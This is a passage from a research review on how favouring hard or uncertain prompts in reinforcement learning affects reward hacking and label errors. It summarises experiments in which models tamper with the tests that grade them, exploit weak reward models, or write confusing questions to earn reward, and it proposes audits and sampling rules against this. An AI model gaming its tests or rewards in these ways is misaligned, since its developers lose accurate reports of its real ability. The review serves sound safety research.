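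Baronio and colleagues think that hacking emerges when tasks exceed a model's ability. On such tasks, the hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive score, so dividing by the standard deviation reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 16 attempts, a lone attempt with a positive score gets an advantage of 3.87, whatever that score is. If each is the only one in its group with a positive score, a copy of the reference that runs no faster gets as much reinforcement as a genuine kernel that runs ten times as fast.

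This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the division. Instead, they switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could solve more of the tasks. It still hacked on some harder tasks by rewriting only the simple operations and leaving the important one to existing software, until stricter checks gave such answers no reward. Training only on easy tasks did not work either. When they tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward soon stopped rising.

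Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, come closer to isolating the effect of how much reward models can earn honestly. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The models could earn full reward either by solving a problem or by tampering with the code that tested their solutions, though no instruction suggested tampering.

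Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five runs of each. For about the first ten steps, they often tampered with the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the altered tests too. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success. Then they went back to tampering, but in a way that let any program pass. At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on new problems when it had access to the tests. Without access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never been able to tamper.

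Wu and Tang then made honest reward easier to earn by training on easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly for the whole run, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. To separate the supply of reward from the choice of problems, they kept the easier problems and limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Both models returned to hacking sooner under lower limits.

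This is good evidence that hacking can start earlier when honest reward is scarce. A rule that favours the hardest prompts would also leave fewer correct attempts in each batch. But a rule that favours uncertain prompts replaces groups in which every attempt got the same reward, so it would usually increase the number of correct attempts that affect the update, and so might delay hacking. These runs are not evidence that labelling mistakes contribute to hacking, since the opportunity to tamper was the same on every problem, hard or easy.

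Difficulty can also affect how often a model tries a hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text-based games so that a program could detect every use of them. Five models played three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty. For most combinations of model and game, the share of plays with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played each game only ten times per level, so the individual rates are rough, with a standard error of about 16 points if the true rate is 50%.

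Roth and colleagues did not train the models, so the tendency they found was already present. This matters for training because a hack's initial frequency partly determines whether it spreads. If models try more hacks on hard prompts, selecting those prompts will put more hacks into each batch from the first step.

### Harder tasks with fewer hacks

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation between difficulty and hacking. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the files they received. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and on harder problems from LeetCode, letting the models see a few of the tests for each problem. The table shows the share of solutions passing these visible tests that a language model judged to be hacks.

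| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The percentages exclude solutions that failed the visible tests. If honest solutions were rarer on LeetCode but hacks were just as easy, hacks would make up a larger share there. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder problems made hacking harder too. In Wu and Tang's experiment, tampering presumably took the same effort on every problem. Difficulty may therefore favour hacking only when the hack stays easy as the task gets harder. The comparison is loose, however, because the two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty and the models had not trained on either.

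In the training runs on arithmetic puzzles, a model's earlier behaviour strongly affected whether it learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. The other six had the same opportunity but got better at the puzzles instead. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained hacks. After this, several models that had not hacked before learned to do so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the hacks from its examples, its hacking stayed near zero on equally hard puzzles.

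Wrong rewards that arise naturally may not lead to hacking at all. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran the MBPP experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 Python exercises, scoring its answers with either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a separate set (about 105 per exercise). There were five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

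Many programs that earned a reward by passing the original tests failed the larger set of tests. But on held-out exercises, the models trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the original tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as small. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

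Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and the share of false positives again did not grow, even though GRPO was reinforcing them. Depending on the model, false positives were the only rewarded attempts in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded attempt, so GRPO reinforced nothing else in those groups. There was no growth in runs of 800 steps either, though for one model a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

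Zhang concludes that the tests mostly let through mistakes that the models already made before training. The untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the exercise that contributed the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on a single exploit. Learning to write a program that mishandles an unusual input in one exercise also does little to help the model pass another, so these errors offer little basis for reward hacking. About half of the false positives were not real bugs, and some were correct programs that the larger set of tests wrongly rejected.

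The experiment is strong evidence that weak tests need not cause hacking in small models over a few hundred steps. It does not show what happens when a rule favours the affected prompts, because both versions used the same exercises without prioritization. On exercises where every passing program from the untrained model was a false positive, 77% of the groups in training had mixed rewards, and about 95% of the rewards in those groups went to false positives. Dynamic sampling would keep the mixed groups, and a rule based on variance might favour many of them.

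### A toy model of how a hack spreads

A simple calculation can separate the effect of scaling, which Baronio and colleagues blame, from the effect of selecting prompts. Suppose that honest attempts at a prompt never succeed and that one hack always earns a reward of 1. The model uses the hack with frequency h, which depends on a single adjustable number x, called a logit:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A small increase in x raises h by h(1 − h) times as much. The expected reward is h, so training that subtracts only the mean reward increases x at a rate of h(1 − h). Multiplying the two gives

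dh/dt = [h(1 − h)]²

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is √(h(1 − h)). This changes the equation to

dh/dt = [h(1 − h)]^1.5

The hack takes 108 units of time to go from 1% of attempts to 50% without the division, and 20 with it. Part of this difference comes from taking larger steps, which a developer could also do by raising the learning rate. At h = 1/2, the division doubles the step. If the developer halves the learning rate to cancel this doubling, the time with the division rises from 20 to 39. The hack still spreads 2.7 times as fast as without the division, because the division enlarges steps most when the hack is rare.

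These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the standard deviation of mixed rewards is never below 0.33, which limits how much the division can enlarge a step. With groups of this size, the same calculation gives 124 units of time without the division and 92 with it, again after matching the steps at h = 1/2. The division therefore speeds up the hack in this model, but only modestly in small groups.

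Competition from honest solutions can matter more. Let the model also solve the prompt honestly with frequency s, and give hacks, honest solutions and failures a logit each. Without the division, the ratio of hacks to honest solutions changes as follows:

d ln(h/s)/dt = (h − s)(1 − h − s)

The hack gains on the honest solution only if it is already the more common of the two. A hack that the model uses 2% of the time falls further behind on a prompt that the model solves honestly 20% of the time, but gains on the honest solution if the model finds that only 1% of the time. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that limiting honest reward makes hacking start earlier. In practice, a hack may have a further advantage that this comparison leaves out, because the same hack can earn rewards on thousands of prompts, while each honest solution may help with only a few.

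Under variance-based sampling, the prompt that only the hack can pass has a weight proportional to h(1 − h), where h is its pass rate. The prompt is therefore rarely sampled at first, sampled most often when the hack works about half the time, and rarely sampled again once the hack almost always works. By then, the training batches may contain fewer hacks than a random sample of prompts would, so a developer who looks only at the batches could underestimate the problem.

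A rule that weights prompts by their failure rate, 1 − h, gives this prompt nearly its full weight from the start. The table compares the rules without the division, assuming the average prompt in the dataset has a variance of 0.1 and a failure rate of 0.5.

| Sampling rule | Time from 1% to 10% | Time from 10% to 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts equally | 95 | 13 | 108 |
| In proportion to variance | 523 | 9 | 532 |
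| In proportion to failure rate | 49 | 9 | 58 |

Favouring hard prompts nearly halves the time the hack takes to spread, while favouring uncertain prompts (variance-based sampling) makes it take about five times as long. Once the hack is fairly common, both rules speed it up. Training on other prompts can make a hack common on a prompt. If the hack has already reached 10% in this way, variance-based sampling helps it spread instead of slowing it.

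The toy model leaves out much of real training, including differences in how easily a model can hack each prompt. But it shows that "favouring difficulty" can speed up or slow down hacking, depending on whether the rule favours hard or uncertain prompts and on how common the hack already is.

### The order of prompts and the timing of hacking

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) directly measure the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Their main environment has 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems and a flaw that lets a model influence its own grading. They trained Qwen3-4B on these problems in different orders, with ten runs per order.

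When training started with the problems that the initial model solved most often, hacking took over earlier than with many of the other problem orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the order leaves hard problems until late in training, when correct attempts become rarer and compete less with any hacks the model has discovered. They did not test this explanation separately.

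They also compared a random order with orders that started with the problems the initial model hacked most or least often. They then tested four orders of their own, chosen with a simulator of how hacking spreads. On average, these delayed the onset of hacking by 97% compared with the four simpler orders. Changing only the order of the problems can therefore change when hacking starts by a factor of about two.

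Deng and colleagues compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 attempts and found that hacking also started earlier in larger groups. They point out that more attempts give a model more chances to discover a rare hack. Some prioritization methods give extra attempts to selected prompts, which could have the same effect on those prompts. A hack's initial frequency was not enough to predict when hacking would start. In one comparison, hacking took longer to dominate in the model that had hacked more often before training.

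These experiments change when each prompt appears, whereas prioritization changes how often it appears or how much it counts. A search for a run that varied only prioritization in a hackable environment, and timed the onset of hacking, found none. Deng and colleagues' environment would suit such an experiment. It could compare four sampling rules, with the same initial model, group size and number of updates, and with no monitor to penalize hacks:

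| Sampling rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All prompts equally | Provides a baseline |
| In proportion to failure rate | Tests the effect of favouring hard prompts |
| In proportion to reward variance | Tests the effect of favouring uncertain prompts |
| Failure-rate weights shuffled among the prompts | Tests the effect of repeating some prompts more than others |

The definition of onset would need to change. Deng and colleagues count hacks among the attempts used for training, but a sampling rule could raise that count just by choosing prompts that are easy to hack. It would be fairer to test the model at regular intervals on a fixed random sample of prompts and define onset as the point when hacks reach half of the attempts on that sample. The experimenters should also report how many problems the model can solve without hacking at that point, because a rule that delayed hacking only by slowing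 all learning would otherwise look safe.

Ten runs per rule would allow for the large variation between runs. Based on Deng and colleagues' figures, each run with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B would take about 13 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so all 40 would take about 530 hours.

To test the role of labelling mistakes, the experimenters could fix the general flaw and run every sampling rule on two versions of the dataset. One version would have exploitable grading errors mostly on hard prompts, and the other would have them spread evenly. If favouring hard prompts made reward hacking start earlier only in the first version, the likely cause would be the extra weight on mistakes. If it did so equally in both, the scarcity of reward earned without hacking would be the better explanation.

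## When the label itself comes from a vote

Some training methods automatically place grading errors on the prompts a model is unsure about, whereas an experimenter has to do so deliberately. When a question has no answer key, a developer can sample several attempts from the model and use the most common answer as the label. The pass rate is then the share of attempts that gave that answer. A rule that favours uncertain prompts, meaning those with middling pass rates, therefore favours prompts where many attempts disagreed with the label.

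### Questions written to split the model

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a system that trains a model on mathematics without any human questions or answers. Two copies of one language model take different roles. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers them. The Solver makes ten attempts at each question, and p is the share that give the most common answer. The Challenger then earns

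reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. The reward is 1 when five of the ten attempts agree, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues justify it with the variance argument for uncertain prompts, which applies to wrong rewards as well as right ones.

After a few training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps the questions for which 3 to 7 of the Solver's ten attempts give the most common answer, and trains the Solver with GRPO to give that answer. The cycle then repeats with the updated Solver.

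Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised it only to 45.0%, while training on human-labelled problems did 0.6 points better than R-Zero. As with other Qwen results, some of R-Zero's gain may come from learning to present answers properly and not from correct labels. Two models derived from Llama gained only two to three points.

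The labels got worse as training went on. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and compared the voted labels with answers from GPT-4o. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also became harder, with the first-round Solver scoring 59% on questions from its own round and 47% on those from the third. GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so its errors may explain some of the fall. A separate check with Gemini as the judge found lower accuracy, which fell from 71% to 49% over three rounds and to 42% in the fourth.

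The models eventually got worse too, and the smaller ones did so sooner. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did best after a single round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then dropped from 49.1% to 46.5%. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause, because the models didn't start to decline at the same label accuracy. The smallest began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training only on self-generated data makes a model's output less varied and strengthens its biases.

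That comparison rules out a single threshold for all models, but smaller models may tolerate fewer errors. Another of their experiments gives some evidence that label accuracy matters. When one set of parameters served as both Challenger and Solver, label accuracy fell from 63% in the first round to 33% in the third, compared with a fall from 71% to 49% for the two-model version. The shared model's scores fell from the second round onwards. Sharing parameters may also have done other damage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

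Removing the agreement filter lowered the average by 1.7 points on mathematics and by 4.5 points on general reasoning, where it eliminated nearly all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues point out that a question on which the attempts hardly agree is often ambiguous or badly posed, so the filter removes some bad labels as well as questions that are too hard. It also removes questions on which eight or more attempts agree, and the experiment did not test the two cutoffs separately.

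### Why the runner-up matters

Whether a prompt falls in the band of 3 to 7 matching answers depends only on the votes for the leading answer. The table shows four ways ten attempts could divide, all within the band. The last column gives the chance that ten new attempts would produce a different label, assuming the votes match the model's true probabilities and the program breaks ties at random.

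| Votes for each answer | R-Zero reward | Leader's votes divided by runner-up's | Chance of a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 6, 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 7, 3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 5 | 11% |

The first and last questions earn the Challenger the same reward, but the first is more than three times as likely to get a different label if the vote is repeated. Its label is also more likely to be wrong. Correct attempts all reach the same answer, while careless mistakes tend to produce different ones, so an answer that four attempts reach separately could well be correct. When five attempts agree and the other five all differ, no other answer has more than one vote.

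*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a system called DiagEvo. Like R-Zero, DiagEvo keeps questions with middling agreement, but it also requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. That test would reject the first two questions in the table and keep the last two. A separate language model also identifies the Solver's recurring mistakes, which DiagEvo stores and uses to guide new questions.

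Adding the ratio test raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-8B-Base by 1.4 points. To measure label quality, Wei and colleagues had differently trained Solvers vote on the same 200 questions per round and compared the results with answers that people had checked. With neither the memory nor the ratio test, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Fifth-round accuracy was 72% with the memory and 75% with both, but that three-point difference is only six questions and could be chance. DiagEvo's mathematics average still began to fall after the fifth round, two rounds later than that of a version without the memory.

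A large lead does not guarantee a correct label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of error. The sampled winner may differ from the answer the model gives most often, or the model's most frequent answer may itself be wrong. In the case of two possible answers, they prove that the first kind of error shrinks exponentially with the number of votes:

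P(sampled winner ≠ model's most frequent answer) ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

Here m is the number of votes and ρ is the chance that a single attempt is correct. If ρ is 0.6, the label is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 votes and 2% of the time with 101. If ρ is 0.4, the same increase in votes raises the chance of a wrong label from about 75% to 98%. Without outside evidence, nobody can generally tell the two situations apart, because a large wrong majority looks just like a large correct one. The bound is also weakest when ρ is near one half, and R-Zero rewards its Challenger most for such questions when there are only two possible answers.

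### Other ways to steady the labels

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds votes from a different model. Its Challenger earns extra reward when three Solvers differ in their most common answers. Two of the Solvers are the same Qwen model with different amounts of sampling randomness, and the third is a Llama model. The bonus depends on the entropy of the three answers and, before weighting, is 0 if all match, 0.58 if only two match and 1 if all differ. Adding a second model can expose a mistake that the first makes consistently, which the first model's own votes would not reveal because they would all agree.

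The resulting Solver averaged 1.3 points more than R-Zero's on three sets of competition problems and 0.6 points less on GSM8K. The Challenger also had an extra round of training, which may explain some of the gain. Selvendran and Zhang ran only one round with the new reward and did not measure label accuracy. Their bonus is meant to find difficult questions, but ambiguous questions can also make different models disagree. The labels still come from a majority vote, so the extra disagreement could make them less reliable.

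*EasyRL* takes the opposite approach and starts with problems on which the model's answers agree. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on 2,000 fairly easy problems with known answers. The model then attempts 18,000 harder problems without labels. If all its answers to a problem agree, that answer becomes the label. If they disagree slightly, the model reviews the candidates and picks one. Problems with more disagreement are left for a later round, when the model may be better at them. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.1% after the first round to 40.3% after the third, compared with 38.5% for a method that used no labels.

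The most trustworthy labels come from questions the model has little left to learn from, since nearly every attempt already matches the label. R-Zero accepts less reliable labels to get groups with mixed rewards. EasyRL at first accepts fewer mixed groups to get more reliable labels, and relies on the model's progress to make harder questions safe to use. Human answers can ease this trade-off. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) kept questions of medium difficulty but mixed in a small share of a human-labelled dataset. With 5% of that dataset, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero.

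The questions can also be flawed. A Challenger rewarded for splitting the Solver's votes can hack that reward by writing confusing questions. In *RISE*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) saw this in models that write questions about images. Without checks, the questions increasingly contained errors, had little to do with the image or had no answer. Their system therefore has the Solver judge whether each question makes sense and whether the voted answer is acceptable. The system raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average on seven benchmarks from 53.4% to 57.4% over 60 steps. But because the Solver is also the judge, the check is likely to miss errors that come from the Solver's own misunderstandings.

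### How most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

*TTRL* (2025) trains a model on a benchmark's questions without using the answers. For each question, the label is chosen by a vote among 64 attempts, and 32 of those attempts are used for training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

This is possible because a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that doesn't match it. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12, but two of ten attempts give 7 and the other eight give eight different wrong numbers. The label is 7, so two attempts are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight correctly get 0, and 80% of the rewards are right. The model's answers to AIME problems were similarly scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of the total. If a correct label makes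 every reward correct, the two percentages imply that about 87% of rewards were right even on the mislabelled problems. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which also uses majority votes as labels, reports a similar gap on AIME 2024, with 17% of labels and 72% of rewards correct.

However, reward accuracy is a misleading guide to what the model learns. If one of eight attempts matches a wrong label and the other seven are wrong in different ways, seven of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO reinforces only the attempt that was wrongly rewarded.

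Accuracy on AIME 2024 nevertheless rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some labels were right from the start, and as the model improved, its votes improved too. Shorter responses may also have helped. *TTRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, with the problems divided into five levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, the average response shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the trained model probably finished more of its answers. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level but only 17 on the hardest.

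A popular wrong answer can also take over during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how each reward increases the answer's share of later votes, which makes it more likely to win again. With only two possible answers and many votes, a model that is right 55% of the time moves towards always being right, and one that is right 45% of the time towards always being wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often each question's winning answer changes, among other signals. Frequent changes indicate a close vote, but they stop once a wrong answer dominates the vote, so this measure is most useful early in training.

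### Preference pairs that models find hard

Labels also come from votes and judgements when developers train models on human preferences. A typical training example is a pair of responses to the same request, with a label showing which one people, or a model acting as their proxy, preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

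In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training worked better without the hardest pairs, across four models and two datasets. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the pairs in the other, then repeated this with two more random splits. They counted a pair as hard if its average loss was high. Mistral-7B beat GPT-4 Turbo in 28.9% of comparisons when it trained on only the easier half of the UltraFeedback dataset, against 12.5% when it trained on every pair. The improvement fell to 12 percentage points after correcting for response length.

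The hard pairs could be mislabelled, or they could be correctly labelled but too difficult for the model. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, the models still got worse. This shows only that most of the labels were not backwards. If a quarter of them had been wrong, reversing them all would have left three quarters wrong. Better evidence is that reversing only the labels a separate reward model flagged as mistaken raised Mistral-7B's win rate by just 0.6 points.

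Larger models could also use more of the data. The best share of pairs to keep, starting from the easiest, was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. Model size doesn't affect whether a label is correct, so some of the pairs that hurt the smallest model were probably labelled correctly. But larger models might also be less affected by wrong labels, which would produce the same pattern.

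Examples from the smaller dataset suggest that both explanations are partly right. Around the point where performance began to fall, the labels were correct, but the tasks required skills such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese to Filipino. Among the hardest examples, Gao and colleagues think wrong labels are likely. In one, the user asked only for punctuation. The rejected response supplied it, while the preferred one added a long description of the Alaskan coast. They show only three pairs from each level, too few to estimate how common such errors are.

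Compared with ordinary DPO, removing the harder half of the pairs lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.4% to 14.5%, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%.

A pair can also be hard because people have good reasons to disagree about it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the causes of disagreement between annotators into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as an underspecified request or the style of the response, rather than careless labelling. If three of five people prefer a short answer and two prefer a detailed one, the majority label records the vote correctly but describes poorly what people want. Using a larger model or reversing the label would not resolve the disagreement, and collecting more votes would only measure the split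 more precisely.

Standard reward models do not represent such splits well. They usually assume that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A three-to-two split corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. But if the dataset contains only the majority label, training treats the majority's choice as the winner every time and keeps pushing the scores further apart. A model trained against those scores can then receive a large reward for a style that 40% of people dislike.

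### Choosing prompts with low reward-model scores

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend favouring harder prompts, partly because they seem less open to reward hacking. The researchers added five million new prompts to a training set of one million and saw no improvement. A reward model had scored the trained model's responses against reference answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references and had earned their scores through reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

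They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added them to the original million. For a model with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. A smaller model kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version trained on the original prompts levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead gave worse results.

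This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because errors affect the two measures of difficulty in opposite ways. Mislabelled preference pairs tend to look hard because the wrong label gives them a high loss, while hackable prompts tend to look easy because the reward model gives bad responses high scores. Weak software tests also make a task look easy when they raise its pass rate. Choosing low-scoring prompts avoids errors that inflate scores, but it could also collect prompts on which the reward model scores good responses too low.

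Shen and colleagues also found that hacking depended on how the responses were graded. Scores on tasks graded by a program rose throughout training. Scores from a reward model that compared responses with known correct answers rose until about step 2,800. Without known answers, scores began to fall after about step 2,100.

The evidence that low-scoring prompts reduce hacking is indirect. Shen and colleagues inferred the reduction from the longer period of improvement, and did not report how often the final models hacked. They also compared the selected tenth with the original prompts and with larger selections, but not with a random tenth of the new prompts, so part of the benefit may have come from adding fewer prompts.

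## How to favour hard prompts without favouring mistakes

Choosing low-scoring prompts avoids one kind of mistake but can make another worse, and most remedies have a similar limit. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Very few of those tests used a rule that favours hard or uncertain prompts.

### Auditing the prompts that the sampler will choose

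Fixing a test or answer key before training benefits every later step. Rerunning the tests on a known solution exposes flaky ones, though catching a test that fails 5% of the time takes dozens of runs. Comparing answer keys with independent solutions exposes wrong and incomplete keys. Zhu and Kang re-checked their mathematics problems and found that 9.0% had incomplete keys. Their final hand check implies, with 95% confidence, that the GPT-5 judge they used had an error rate below about 3%.

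They wanted a set of wrong answers, however, so throwing one out by mistake only made the set smaller. Letting a model rewrite answer keys is riskier, because a bad rewrite creates a new flawed prompt, probably with a key that models tend to match. Automatic repairs of software tests carry the same risk. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on the reference solution catches that failure with little effort. An automated loop in the same audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

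Human review costs more, but reviewers can find more flawed prompts in the same number of checks if they check only prompts selected for training. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, 5% of them flawed, and reviewers can check 500. If they choose the 500 at random from the whole dataset, they will find about 25 flawed prompts. If the training filter keeps 60% of the flawed prompts and 25% of the sound ones, it selects 2,675 prompts, of which 300, or 11.2%, are flawed. Reviewers who check 500 of these at random will find about 56 flawed prompts.

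Comparing 56 with 25 understates the advantage of targeted review, because the filter would have rejected 10 of the 25 flawed prompts in the random review anyway. Targeted review removes 56 of the 300 flawed prompts that the model would otherwise train on, while random review removes 15.

Targeting also helps when the filter rejects most flawed prompts. If the filter keeps only 10% of them, 2.1% of the selected prompts are flawed, and 500 targeted checks find only about 10. The same number of random checks finds 25, but only two or three of those would have reached training. In both cases, targeting catches about four times as many of the flaws that would have reached training, because the filter selects about a quarter of the dataset and reviewers check only that quarter.

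The selection changes as the model improves, so it makes sense to spread the checks over the run. Reviewers should also keep some checks random, since a targeted sample gives a poor estimate of the error rate of the whole dataset.

Zhang shows that a small audit can predict which tasks will produce wrong rewards. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the rewards later given to false positives, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of those rewards.

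The audit needs a better set of tests to compare against, and a developer who has one could train on it instead. The audit is more useful when those tests are too slow or expensive to run on every attempt. Repairs may also matter less for accuracy than for measuring performance correctly, since Zhang's larger tests barely changed accuracy on new problems. However, prioritization could make repairs more important by favouring tasks with weak tests.

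### Buying true labels for a fifth of the problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on mathematics problems using majority votes as labels, and replaced the vote with the true answer for a fifth of the problems. Accuracy rose and then collapsed when they chose that fifth at random, by how widely the model's answers varied, or by the probability the model gave its responses. A fourth rule largely avoided the collapse, but using it required knowing the true answers before choosing which problems to label. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which says that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when targeted but not when chosen at random.

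That rule ranks prompts by how much the true label would change the update:

gap = length of (advantages under the true label − advantages under the voted label)

Suppose that four of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and two give other wrong answers. The vote assigns an advantage of +1 to the four matching attempts and −1 to the rest. The true label would assign +1.73 to the two correct attempts and −0.58 to the others, so the gap between the two sets of advantages is about 5.0. If none of the eight attempts were correct, the true label would make every advantage zero, and the gap would be 2.8. If the vote were right, the gap would be zero. A true label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes solves the prompt but a wrong answer wins the vote.

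CARE, the practical version, trains small classifiers to predict whether each vote is right and, if it is wrong, how large the gap is. It requests labels where the predicted gap is largest, keeps the votes that look most reliable but gives them less weight, and drops the other prompts. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| True labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
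|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 100% | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise the score of each run's best checkpoint, so these scores can hide a later collapse. Even by this measure, choosing by the true gap did not help the smallest model. CARE's lead comes partly from dropping prompts. The four other ways of spending the 20% budget all did better when the researchers removed the voted labels and trained only on the purchased ones. CARE's choice of which labels to purchase also contributes, because its accuracy fell when it chose at random from the prompts with unreliable votes.

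These problems had no answer keys, but the lesson probably also applies to auditing keys that may be wrong. Choosing the prompts with the most varied answers did no better than choosing at random, so a reviewer should not simply start with the most uncertain prompts. Among the prompts the sampler will use, the best ones to check are those where another plausible answer would reverse many of the advantages. Wang and colleagues did not combine their method with a rule that favours hard prompts.

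### Cutoffs and caps

A developer can also change the selection rule so that the remaining mistakes do less damage. One option is to exclude prompts with the lowest pass rates, for example by requiring at least two rewards in a group of attempts. If a verifier rewards 2% of incorrect attempts and the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, about 21% of groups of eight contain at least one reward, and most of those rewards are false. Only 2% of groups contain two or more, so the requirement removes nine tenths of the groups that would have changed the model. It also removes groups from prompts that the model solves more often. At a solve rate of 20%, the share of groups that can change the model falls from 86% to 54%.

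This cutoff protects against scattered false positives, but it doesn't catch a wrong answer key that half of the attempts match, and it discards real first successes on hard problems. The experimental support is also mixed, since Bae and colleagues' filters helped only when they excluded both very low and very high pass rates. A single group of eight attempts measures difficulty poorly, so basing the cutoff on a prompt's record over several passes through the data would be safer.

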